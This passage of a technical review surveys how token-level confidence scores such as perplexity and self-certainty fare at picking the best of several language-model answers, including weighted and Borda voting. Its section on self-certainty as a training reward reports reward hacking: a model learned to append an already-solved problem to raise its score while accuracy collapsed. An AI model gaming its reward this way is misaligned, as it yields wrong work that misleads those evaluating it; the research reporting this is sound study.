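The mix of tokens shifts the scores, but correcting for it barely improves the ranking of candidates. One likely reason is that candidates for the same question have similar mixes, since they solve the same problem in much the same format. The mix could matter more when some candidates are mostly formulas and others mostly prose, or when scores are compared between models with different tokenizers.

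### Confident copying

In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied individual tokens in automatic post-editing, where a model is given a sentence and its machine translation and corrects the translation. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight Google model, on professional corrections of English literature translated into Sinhala. They compared 20,784 tokens of its output with both the machine translation and a human correction.

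| What the model did | Share of tokens | Average probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, and the human kept it too | 64.5% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Copied, but the human changed it | 29.0% | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Changed it, but the human kept it | 5.2% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Changed it as the human did | 1.2% | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The probabilities indicate whether the model copied or changed the text, but not whether the result was correct. Errors the model left uncorrected had the same average probability as text it was right to copy. A best-of-N selector based on these probabilities would tend to choose the candidate that copied the most.

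About half of the human corrections to the literary texts were purely stylistic, so a missed correction in this table is not always an error. That could explain some of the overlap, since high confidence is appropriate for a translation that was already acceptable. In data with more genuine errors, correct decisions had slightly higher average probabilities than incorrect ones. On translations from a weaker system, the average was 0.90 for correct copies and 0.86 for missed corrections, and 0.84 for correct changes and 0.77 for unnecessary ones. On news texts, the corresponding averages were 0.99 and 0.97 for copies and 0.95 and 0.90 for changes. Confidence therefore helped somewhat to identify good changes, but many unnecessary changes still had probabilities above 0.9.

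Wijesiri and colleagues also tested whether confidence could guide the editing. During generation, they penalised tokens that departed from the machine translation. One version applied the same penalty everywhere, another relaxed it where the model gave a change higher probability than copying, and a third relaxed it where the model had low entropy. If confidence identified good changes, the second and third versions should have done better than the first. The table gives the translation edit rate, which measures how much editing is needed to turn an output into the human correction. Lower is better.

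| Method | Literature | Weaker translations | English–Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, unedited | 24.98 | 59.19 | 22.93 |
| Model without a penalty | 25.85 | 56.89 | 22.24 |
| Same penalty everywhere | 24.98 | 55.21 | 21.73 |
| Relaxed where the model prefers a change | 25.37 | 56.58 | 21.83 |
| Relaxed where entropy is low | 25.72 | 56.99 | 22.06 |

The penalty that ignored confidence was best in every column, and the entropy-based one was the worst of the three. On the literary texts, the best penalty only brought the model back to the quality of the unedited translation. On the other two sets, the model had learned some useful changes, but using its confidence to decide which to allow still gave worse results than ignoring it.

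### Fluent wrong answers and fluent refusals

Short factual answers contain little or no reasoning, so they show how average log-probability relates to factual correctness alone. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered each one once with greedy decoding. The average log-probability per token was about −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for the others, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.86. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and Kazei calls the measure weakly informative rather than a usable predictor.

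These answers are to different questions, so the score could look better simply by being higher on easy ones, but it followed difficulty only partly. The model got 62% of the well-known facts right, 33% of the obscure ones, and 20% of those that postdate its training data. Average log-probability was −0.120 for the well-known facts, −0.149 for the obscure ones and −0.145 for the most recent ones, so it did not fall further on the recent facts, where the model was least accurate.

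Refusals are part of the reason. Many of the recent questions led the model to reply that no official announcement had been made or that a film did not exist, and these stock sentences are easy to predict. The five refusals with the highest scores had average log-probabilities between −0.04 and −0.06, well above the average for correct answers. A perplexity selector would choose such a refusal over a typical correct answer if both were in the pool.

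The most confident wrong answers were equally fluent. When asked who was US president from 1909 to 1913, the model named Theodore Roosevelt instead of William Howard Taft, with an average log-probability of −0.05. When asked who was chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, it named Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt, with the same score. Both men held the right office at roughly the right time. The rest of each sentence restates the question, and those predictable tokens dominate the average.

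### After fine-tuning

Further training can change confidence scores even when the quality of the output stays the same. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example answers for one task. It covers all 216 combinations of six models, three tasks and twelve scores. The tasks are English-to-Afrikaans translation, questions about a passage of text (SQuAD) and grade-school math problems (GSM8K).

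The paper describes its results in terms of calibration, but its measure depends only on the order of the scores. It removes outputs one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of the rest. The prediction-rejection ratio compares the area under the resulting curve with the areas for random removal and for an oracle that always removes the worst output:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

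A value of 1 means the confidence score does as well as the oracle, 0 means it does no better than random, and a negative value means the more confident outputs tend to be worse.

Fine-tuning lowered this ratio in 112 combinations, 43 of them significantly, and raised it in 104, 47 of them significantly. The near-even split may be partly an artefact, so it may not show that the direction is unpredictable. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the changes for average entropy and average log-probability are almost equal in size and opposite in sign, for example −0.638 and +0.626 for one model on SQuAD. This would happen if high entropy had been counted as high confidence, because an improvement in one score would then appear as a decline in the other.

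The results for average log-probability alone, which are the ones relevant to perplexity, do not have this problem. The ratio rose in 13 of the 18 combinations and fell in the other five. Four of the declines were on GSM8K, where the ratio fell by 0.26 to 0.47 for the four smaller models but rose for the two largest, by 0.13 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-14B. Fine-tuning can therefore make log-probability a much worse guide to correctness in mathematics, but does not always do so.

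*Confident in a Confidence Score* also reports that the log-probabilities of individual outputs tended to rise from one pass through the training data to the next, whether or not the outputs improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, confidence rose without any improvement in quality in 45% of cases, and with an improvement in only 8%. One suggested reason is that fine-tuning raises the probability of any text that resembles the training examples. On SQuAD and GSM8K, outputs had higher confidence when their inputs were more similar to the training data, but the relation was weak.

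Fine-tuning harms selection only if it raises the scores of some candidates more than others, for instance those that imitate the style of the training answers. Comparisons between different inputs cannot show whether this happens, so anyone who selects by perplexity would have to test that method again on the fine-tuned model, with several candidates per question.

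## Hard problems, large N and confidently wrong candidates

AUROC measures how often a right candidate outscores a wrong one, but a best-of-N selector returns only the highest-scoring candidate. When N is large, that candidate comes from the top tail of the score distribution, where wrong candidates can outnumber right ones even if right ones score higher on average.

### What the highest score selects

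Suppose half the candidates for a question are correct. Their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1, while the scores of the incorrect half have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The gap between a random correct score and a random incorrect one is then normal with mean 0.2 and variance 1² + 1.5² = 3.25, so the correct candidate scores higher with probability

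$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{3.25}}\right) \approx 0.54,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

By this measure the score is slightly useful, but high scores suggest that a candidate is incorrect. A score of 3 is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean for correct candidates, and only 0.26% of them exceed it. It is 2 standard deviations above the mean for incorrect candidates, and 2.3% of them exceed it. Incorrect candidates are therefore about nine times as common as correct ones above a score of 3.

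Candidates that score above about 1.6 are more likely to be wrong than right. About 11% of candidates score that high, so a pool of eight contains at least one of them 61% of the time. The accuracy of picking the highest-scoring candidate changes with N as follows.

| N | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 52% | 42% | 34% | 17% |

With two candidates, the selector is two points more accurate than a random pick, but with eight it is less accurate. Its accuracy tends to 0 as N grows, even though a large pool almost certainly contains a correct candidate.

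Whether a larger N helps depends on which group's scores vary more, those of correct or incorrect candidates. If the two standard deviations are swapped, a correct candidate still outscores an incorrect one 54% of the time, but correct candidates are 23 times as common as incorrect ones above a score of 3, so a larger N helps. Within-question discrimination is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict how a selector will do at N = 64. Testing that requires selecting from pools of 64.

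The scores of wrong candidates may vary more than those of correct ones, because a muddled derivation tends to score low while a loop or an unchecked wrong shortcut tends to score high. The likelihood trap in GPT-2's text and the decline in Meena's replies at N = 400 fit the same pattern.

### Confidence on problems the model rarely solves

Kong and colleagues tested selection at large N on recent, difficult tasks. They drew 256 responses per question from each model, picked random pools from these, and repeated each selection ten times. Their confidence score is the top-K version of self-certainty, computed from only the five most likely tokens, so the results are weak evidence about full self-certainty. They chose a small K partly because commercial services return few log-probabilities. For GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, the top five tokens held 94% of the probability.

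With GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, correct LiveCodeBench programs had higher average confidence than incorrect ones. The order reversed on problems the model solved less than 20% of the time, where incorrect programs averaged 9.03 and correct ones 8.79. The scores of incorrect programs were also more spread out, with a long tail of very high values.

The reversal in the averages is small. On these hard problems, the AUROC of average confidence was 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B (95% interval 0.44 to 0.50) and 0.50 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Confidence is close to uninformative for a typical pair, so the long tail probably does more harm than the reversal. The two averages also pool different problems, which may explain part of the gap between them.

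The next table gives accuracy in per cent with 64 candidates. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament of February 2025.

| Task and model | Pass@1 | Confidence, whole response | Confidence, last 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 65.7 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B | 80.2 | 79.0 | 76.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1 distill 7B | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
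| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Next-80B | 55.3 | 53.2 | 55.4 |
| HMMT, GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5 | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| HMMT, Qwen3-Next-80B | 52.6 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-20B | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-Next-80B | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

Selecting by whole-response confidence fell below Pass@1 in seven of the eight settings, and these losses do not look like chance variation. Some are too small to mean much, though, and HMMT has only 30 problems, so the drop from 76.5% to 68.0% is two or three problems.

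The DeepSeek distill is the exception, gaining 7 points. It had the lowest Pass@1, so a model's weakness alone does not make selection by confidence fail. Confidence may have helped here because small models produce more derailed responses, which tend to have low confidence and are easy to reject.

When GPT-OSS-20B wrote LiveCodeBench programs, selection by average confidence improved at first and then got much worse as N rose towards 128. Other studies have found similar losses with other versions of the score. Zhou and colleagues used the top-20 version to pick the most confident of 256 responses. Over five models and three benchmarks, the picks were right 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 78.7% for a vote. On AIME 2025 the gap was almost ten points.

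Full self-certainty can also become less accurate as N grows. In *Maximizing Prefix-Confidence at Test-Time Efficiently Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Otth, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) tested it on five sets of mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model. The base model averaged 47.3%, while picking the response with the highest self-certainty gave 45.2% with eight candidates and 43.3% with 16. They suspect that differences in length distort the score but did not test this. In Ontalvilla and colleagues' experiment with Llama, full self-certainty also ended slightly below a random pick at N = 256, whereas Kang and colleagues saw it improve up to N = 64.

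A vote can also fail on hard questions, when a wrong answer is the most common one, but a single odd candidate cannot determine the result. For example, a vote over GPT-OSS-20B's HMMT answers was 92.7% accurate, so the right answer was usually the most common one even on problems where the most confident response was wrong.

A model's confidence can also limit which answers a pool contains. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that, for models trained on worked MATH solutions, further training lowered the chance of finding a correct answer among many samples. It attributes this to overconfidence. The model gives its greedy response a very high probability whether or not it is right, so when that response is wrong, a large pool mostly repeats it and may contain no correct answer for a selector to choose.

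### A score that penalises early confidence

Kong and colleagues argue that confidence means different things at different points in a response. High confidence at the end suggests that the reasoning has led somewhere definite. High confidence near the start of a hard problem may mean that the model has settled on one approach without considering others. Their score, which they call consilience, is

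$$S = C_{\text{final}} - \alpha\, C_{\text{initial}},$$

with $\alpha = 3$. Each term is the average confidence over a window that covers 20% of the response or, in another version, 2,048 tokens. The initial window starts after the first 5% of the response, because candidates for the same question have very similar confidence in their opening words. The recommended form scores only the reasoning and leaves out the final answer.

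The weight of 3 makes $S$ mostly a penalty on early confidence. If the two terms varied equally and independently among candidates, the initial term would account for 90% of the variance of $S$. Kong and colleagues say that the weight must exceed 1 because confidence normally starts low and ends high, but a rise that all candidates share does not affect their ranking. A weight of 3 makes sense only if low early confidence is itself a good sign, or if early confidence varies much less than late confidence.

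The table shows the change from Pass@1, in percentage points, for the two versions that score only the reasoning, again with 64 candidates.

| Task and model | 20% windows | 2,048-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | +4.0 | +2.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1 distill 7B | +6.2 | +9.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Next-80B | +3.4 | +5.1 |
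| HMMT, GPT-OSS-20B | +1.5 | +4.2 |
| HMMT, Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.6 | +1.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-20B | +0.2 | +2.0 |

In almost every setting, the score avoids the losses that plain confidence causes, and its gains are clearest on code. Where voting is possible, it gains much more than the score does. On HMMT with GPT-OSS-20B, the better version of the score reached 80.7%, 12 points below voting.

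Leaving out the final answer improves accuracy a lot for some models. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 69.7% when the 20% windows covered only its reasoning, but 62.2%, below Pass@1, when they covered its complete responses. Qwen3-Next-80B did slightly better with complete responses. It often continues its reasoning in code comments, so its final answers also contain useful information.

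#### Difficulty and tuning

To see where the gains come from, Kong and colleagues divided the LiveCodeBench problems into three equal groups by each model's success rate.

| Model | Selector | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Average confidence | 99.9 | 58.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Consilience | 99.9 | 70.3 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Average confidence | 100.0 | 74.9 | 13.4 |
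| GPT-OSS-120B | Consilience | 99.1 | 88.6 | 17.2 |

The gains are largest on problems of medium difficulty, at 12 to 14 points, compared with about 4 on the hardest. The table doesn't give Pass@1 for each difficulty group, but GPT-OSS-120B's overall Pass@1 was 65.7%. Its Pass@1 on the easy third can be at most 100%, so a random pick must average at least 48.6% on the other two thirds. Selection by average confidence did worse than that, averaging 44.2%, while consilience averaged 52.9%.

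Kong and colleagues fixed the settings on a single case, Qwen3-Next-80B on LiveCodeBench, before trying the others, so the remaining results are a fair test of $\alpha = 3$ but not of which window version to use. They also searched for the best settings in each case and measured accuracy on held-out problems. For GPT-OSS-120B on LiveCodeBench, Pass@1 was 65.3%, the fixed settings gave 70.2% and the tuned ones 72.8%. Settings tuned on GPT-OSS-20B's programs also helped on its HMMT answers, where accuracy was 80.2%, compared with a Pass@1 of 75.9%. The paper says the fixed settings achieve 72% to 78% of the available gain, but its printed figures give 31% to 65%. Someone with a few dozen labelled problems could therefore gain noticeably by tuning. Kong and colleagues recommend values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 5, since accuracy declines when the penalty is too strong and the score starts to reward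 confusion.

Consilience also helped outside contest problems. With eight candidates from GPT-OSS-20B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it raised accuracy from 25.9% to 30.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, where software agents fix real bugs, applying it to large edits raised the share of issues resolved from 23.0% to 26.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 65.3% to 67.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Some of the SWE-bench gain may come from first filtering the candidates to edits made with the same kind of command, because the experiment had no control that picked a random edit from the filtered pool.

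#### What low early confidence might reflect

Kong and colleagues illustrate the idea with a problem about paths in a tree, which Qwen3-Next-80B solved in 4 of 128 attempts. A valid path may not contain the same value twice. Average confidence selects a response that immediately adopts the rule of stopping the search when a value repeats, and soon starts writing code. That rule misses valid paths that begin lower in the tree. Consilience selects a response that considers where a path may begin throughout its first 2,048 tokens, and eventually reaches the correct rule. Early confidence was 11.27 in the wrong response and 5.56 in the right one.

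The example fits their account, but also a simpler one. Code, symbols and digits have much higher token-level confidence than ordinary words, so a response that reaches code early will have high early confidence whatever the quality of its reasoning. Consilience may partly measure how long a response stays in prose. That could still be useful on hard programming problems, where planning helps, but it would be less likely to help on other tasks.

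### Conflicting results on early confidence

Three studies disagree about early confidence. Kong and colleagues prefer responses with low early confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that the first 1,000 tokens carry no information about which response to a question is right, with a within-question AUROC of 0.500. Otth and colleagues improved accuracy by selecting responses with high early confidence.

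Otth and colleagues generate only the first 32 tokens of each candidate, then complete the opening with the highest confidence. All the openings have the same length, so length cannot distort the choice. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 16 openings.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.6 | 73.6 | 55.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 47.3 |
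| Log-probability of opening | 85.1 | 73.4 | 58.8 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50.1 |
| Self-certainty of opening | 86.4 | 73.0 | 57.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 49.3 |

This took 19 seconds per question. A vote over four full responses took 43 seconds and averaged 50.5%. The improvement is less solid than the average makes it look, because nearly all of it comes from three contests with 100 problems in total, where selection by log-probability solved four or five more than the base model. The reported standard errors measure variation between random seeds, not how much the result depends on this particular set of problems.

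Kong and colleagues propose that difficulty explains the disagreement, because a confident start is a good sign on easy problems but a bad one on hard problems. The gains Otth and colleagues found do not fit this explanation. Log-probability selection changed accuracy by half a point or less on GSM8K and MATH-500, where their model already did well. It helped on AIME, where the base model solved only 10% to 13% of the problems.

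A better explanation may be that the three studies measured different text. In a response of 10,000 tokens, about the average in Zhou and colleagues' data, consilience's initial window covers tokens 501 to 2,500. Only a quarter of that window lies within the first 1,000 tokens, and none within the first 32. The example openings in Otth and colleagues' paper mostly restate the task, so choosing among them means choosing a style of answer. By token 2,500, however, a reasoning model's response may already follow a particular method.

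The studies also used different tasks. The case for penalising early confidence is strongest on code, which neither of the other studies tested. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, confidence rose more from the initial to the final window in correct responses than in incorrect ones, and the difference was statistically clear for both models Kong and colleagues checked. On GPQA-Diamond the difference was about half as large and of borderline significance, and HMMT had too few hard problems (seven) to show whether there was one. Zhou and colleagues used GPQA-Diamond and AIME, so their null result conflicts less with Kong and colleagues' results than it appears to.

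Difficulty could still play some part. Zhou and colleagues average over all questions with mixed outcomes, so a positive relation on easier questions could cancel out a negative one on harder questions. But it would be a coincidence for this to happen in all five models, whose results were all close to 0.5. None of these differences explains why confident openings helped a small model on problems it usually fails. Scoring all three windows on the same responses, separately for each level of difficulty, would show whether the sign really changes.

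The evidence on late confidence is more consistent, at least for pairs of responses. In Zhou and colleagues' data, confidence over the last 1,000 tokens had an AUROC of 0.626, and shorter windows did slightly better. The AUROC was 0.651 for the last 5% of a response and 0.617 for the last 20%, the length that Kong and colleagues use. Late windows help most with scores that are almost uninformative over the whole response. The AUROC of negative entropy rose from 0.532 over the whole response to 0.589 over the last 1,000 tokens, and perplexity might improve in the same way.

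Yet selecting the candidate with the highest late confidence often lowered accuracy in Kong and colleagues' experiments, as the last column of their results with 64 candidates shows. The two findings are compatible because a score can favour the correct candidate in most pairs and still rank a wrong one first in a large pool, as in the example with two normal distributions.

### Self-certainty as a training reward

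Training a model to maximise a score tests that score more severely than selection does. A selector chooses among texts the model has already written, while training repeatedly changes what the model writes in whatever direction raises the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes this danger as Goodhart's law, where a measure can correlate well with success at a task until it is strongly optimised, and then the correlation breaks down.

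When Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as the only reward, training raised or lowered the probability of response $i$ in proportion to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}{\text{std}(u_1,\dots,u_G)},$$

where $u_i$ is its self-certainty and $G$ is the number of responses to the same question. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point. Training therefore relies on within-question differences, just as selection does.

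The results looked good at first. Besides improving on MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K and from 9.3% to 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, although it trained only on mathematics. Rewarding correct answers gave 82.6% and 8.5%, respectively. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer gave 82.0% on GSM8K and matched rewarding correct answers on MATH-500. So on mathematics, majority voting worked better than self-certainty as a reward, as it does for selecting answers.

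Zhao and colleagues also found that a model can learn to exploit the self-certainty reward. In one run, they computed self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model. Around the 100th update, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This is direct evidence against the claim that padding cannot raise self-certainty. The exploit did not appear when they updated the scoring model together with the model being trained, and they concluded that doing so prevents it.

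Later work did not find this to be enough. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on the same mathematics problems with three rewards: self-certainty, negative entropy and average log-probability. One of the models was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that Zhao and colleagues had used, and the number of problems per update and the strength of the penalty also matched their experiment. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving.

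Much of the early gain came from following instructions better, and reasoning improved little. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little or got worse. As training went on, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a reconsideration. Token-level confidence tends to drop at such words, so a reward for confidence discourages them even when the model needs to reconsider to solve the problem.

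In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the average self-certainty of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between updates 30 and 80, while its accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also ended at zero. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most certain responses in each group and 0 to the rest raised peak accuracy to 75.9%, but accuracy still fell to 6.1% by the end.

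They also construct a simple case in which this must happen. A model can give three kinds of response: a common wrong one, a correct one with higher self-certainty, and a rare wrong one with the highest self-certainty. Training multiplies their probabilities by 1, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{2\theta}$ and rescales them to sum to 1, with $\theta$ growing as training continues.

| $\theta$ | Common wrong response | Correct response | Rare, most certain wrong response |
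|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | 0% | 4% | 95% |

As N grows, accuracy rises while the correct response replaces the common wrong one, then falls as the rare wrong one is selected more often. The average self-certainty of the selected responses keeps rising as accuracy falls.

Best-of-N selection from the untrained model in this example follows the same pattern. The selector succeeds if the pool contains a correct response and none of the rare wrong ones. The probability of this is $0.99^N - 0.80^N$, which is 19% for one candidate, 82% for 16, 53% for 64 and 2% for 400. With the same model, a score can therefore be very useful at moderate N but almost always select a wrong response at large N.

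How quickly training fails depends on which tokens earn the reward. Lu and colleagues ranked the tokens of each response by self-certainty and rewarded the average over only part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave fast gains followed by a steep decline. With the least certain tenth, accuracy was still about 60% at the end of training. Their own method averages self-certainty separately in each of ten windows along the ranking. It rewards a response only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other responses, each in at least eight windows, so a few extremely certain passages can't decide the comparison.

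With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on 12 benchmarks rose from 39.2% to 45.3% by the end of training. Ordinary self-certainty training reached 43.5% at its best checkpoint, but identifying that checkpoint required known answers. The new method also ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens, and it beat training on correct answers for two of the three models. Some of its advantage may therefore have little to do with recognising correct reasoning.

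A collapse in training shows what kinds of text have the highest self-certainty. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the collapsed model repeatedly lists and rechecks the divisors of a number but leaves out 142, which it had calculated earlier in the same response. The answer is wrong, but the response has higher self-certainty than the one from the best checkpoint. Picking the most certain of eight responses may still work, because training can reach texts that the original model would almost never produce.

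## Combining votes with confidence

A majority vote compares the candidates' final answers and counts each candidate equally, however weak its reasoning. A confidence score rates each candidate separately, regardless of whether any other candidate gives the same answer. Because the two methods use different information, Kang and colleagues expect a selector that combines them to beat either one alone.

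The usual way to join them is a weighted vote. Candidate $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ that depends on its confidence, and the selector returns the answer with the largest total weight:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

With equal weights, the selector takes an ordinary vote. If one candidate's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others, the selector returns that candidate's answer. Most of the methods below fall between these extremes and differ in how they turn confidence into weights.

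Suppose $n_c$ candidates give the correct answer with average weight $\bar{w}_c$, and $n_w$ give the strongest wrong answer with average weight $\bar{w}_w$. The correct answer beats it if

$$\frac{\bar{w}_c}{\bar{w}_w} > \frac{n_w}{n_c}.$$

Correct candidates that are outnumbered win a weighted vote only if their higher scores make up for their smaller number. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five candidates give the same wrong answer with weight 1, and the fifth gives the correct answer with weight 2. The scores rank the correct candidate first, so picking the highest would succeed, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. If one of the wrong candidates had the weight of 2 instead, the wrong answer would still win, by 5 to 1. The accuracy of a weighted vote is therefore a poor measure of the quality of its scores.

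Weighting votes by confidence helps more when the vote is close. Taubenfeld and colleagues consider a model that gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. An ordinary vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If every correct sample counts double, the correct answer needs only a third of the votes, and seven samples are enough. Real confidence scores are much less reliable, because they only weakly distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question.

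### Why raw scores make poor weights

Wang and colleagues tested weighted votes when they introduced self-consistency. With PaLM-540B on GSM8K, weighting each response by its length-normalised probability gave 74.1% accuracy, against 74.4% for the plain vote. These probabilities were so similar that the weights hardly mattered. Weighting by the probability of the whole response gave only 59.9%, because those weights differ too much. A gap of 10 in summed log-probability makes the likelier response count 22,000 times as much as the other, so a single candidate can decide the result.

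Kang and colleagues compared several ways of combining self-certainty with answers on MATH, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 58.60 | 63.40 |
| Sum of self-certainty for each answer | 59.06 | 63.51 |
| Average self-certainty for each answer | 46.92 | 32.94 |
| Borda voting, p = 0.5 | 59.08 | 63.71 |
| Borda voting, p = 1.2 | 58.86 | 64.10 |

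The sum stays close to the plain vote because self-certainty scores differ little in relative terms. A response that scores 17.8 has only 4% more weight than one that scores 17.1. The sum also depends on the scale of the score. Adding a constant to every score, as the cross-entropy form of self-certainty does, keeps the responses in the same order by score but makes their weights more equal.

The average does far worse because it ignores how many candidates gave an answer. Suppose 30 of 64 candidates give the correct answer, and their scores have a mean of 17.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average for the correct answer will be very close to 17.0. Ten other candidates each give a different wrong answer, with a mean score of 16.5 and the same standard deviation. The highest of those ten scores is typically about 17.3. Only one candidate gave the answer with that score, so the answer's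 average is also about 17.3, and it is chosen over the correct answer.

Picking the single most certain candidate would usually succeed in this example, because the best of the 30 correct scores is typically about 18.0. Averaging evens out high scores that occur by chance when many candidates share an answer, but not when the answer is rare. Larger pools contain more answers that appear only once, which would explain why accuracy falls as the pool grows from 8 to 64 candidates. Wang and colleagues saw a similar collapse in accuracy, to 22.1% on GSM8K, when they averaged normalised probabilities.

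### Borda voting

Borda voting avoids problems of scale by using only the order of the scores. Kang and colleagues based it on the Borda count, an election method that awards points by rank. The selector ranks the N candidates from most to least self-certain, and the candidate with rank $r$ casts

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

votes for its answer. With $p = 0$ every candidate has one vote, as in a plain majority vote. As $p$ grows, the top-ranked candidate increasingly dominates, and the method approaches selection by self-certainty alone.

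Kang and colleagues illustrate Borda voting with the six responses to the problem about 16 glasses, where the plain vote picked \$50 and self-certainty picked \$12.50. Borda voting picks the correct answer, \$64. This can happen if the two correct responses rank second and third. With $p = 1$, \$64 would then get 5 + 4 = 9 votes, while the top-ranked \$12.50 would get 6 and \$50 would get 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. With $p = 3$, \$12.50 would beat \$64 by 216 votes to 189. In the four-to-one example, by contrast, the correct candidate ranks first and wins only if $p$ is above about 2.4.

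The gains over a plain vote were small on all four of Kang and colleagues' short-answer benchmarks. At the largest N they tested, the best $p$ added 0.1 points on GSM8K, 0.4 on LiveBench-Math, 0.7 on MATH and 0.8 on CRUXEval-O. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because $p$ was chosen on the same questions used to measure them. Too large a $p$ can also make accuracy worse than a plain vote. On MATH with 64 candidates, $p = 2$ gave 60.02%, more than three points below the plain vote.

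The best $p$ on MATH rose from 0.5 with 8 candidates to 1.2 with 64. One likely reason is that a given $p$ gives the top candidate a larger share of the votes in a smaller pool. With $p = 1.2$, that candidate accounts for 24% of the votes in a pool of 8 but 3% in a pool of 64. As a rule of thumb, Kang and colleagues suggest $p = 0.3$ for up to 16 candidates and $p = 1.2$ for 32 or more, though they prefer to tune $p$.

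In their single run with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Borda voting helped most at the smallest N. It raised accuracy from 83.64% to 84.79% with four candidates, and from 87.62% to 88.06% with 64. Four votes often tie, and almost any sensible use of confidence will break a tie better than chance.

### Softmax weights

Taubenfeld and colleagues keep the size of the differences between scores but make their influence adjustable. If candidate $i$ has confidence $c_i$, its weight is

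$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{c_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a temperature that has nothing to do with the one used for sampling. The denominator is the same for all candidates, so it doesn't affect which answer wins. A gap of $g$ between two scores multiplies the weight by $e^{g/T}$. A very high $T$ gives a plain vote, and a $T$ near zero gives selection by confidence alone. If the 2 and the 1s in the four-to-one example are confidence scores, the correct candidate wins when $e^{1/T}$ exceeds 4, which requires $T$ below 0.72.

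The right temperature depends on the scale of the score. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its response being right, lies between 0 and 1, so at $T = 1$ one candidate can count at most 2.7 times as much as another. Ratings from 0 to 100 have the opposite problem, since at $T = 1$ a candidate rated 10 points higher counts 22,000 times as much. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned $T$ for each model and score on a tenth of the data. Compared with $T = 1$, tuning raised the share of samples saved from 30% to 46% for P(True), and from −1% to 30% for the ratings.

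They measured savings by counting how many responses a plain vote needs to match a weighted vote. For each question, they drew 500 random sets from a pool of 30 responses. Ten responses weighted by P(True) matched a plain vote of 18.6 on average, a saving of 46%. Ten weighted by response probability, the inverse of perplexity, matched 14.6, a saving of 31%. When a plain vote did not match the weighted vote within 30 responses, they recorded 31, so the true saving may be larger.

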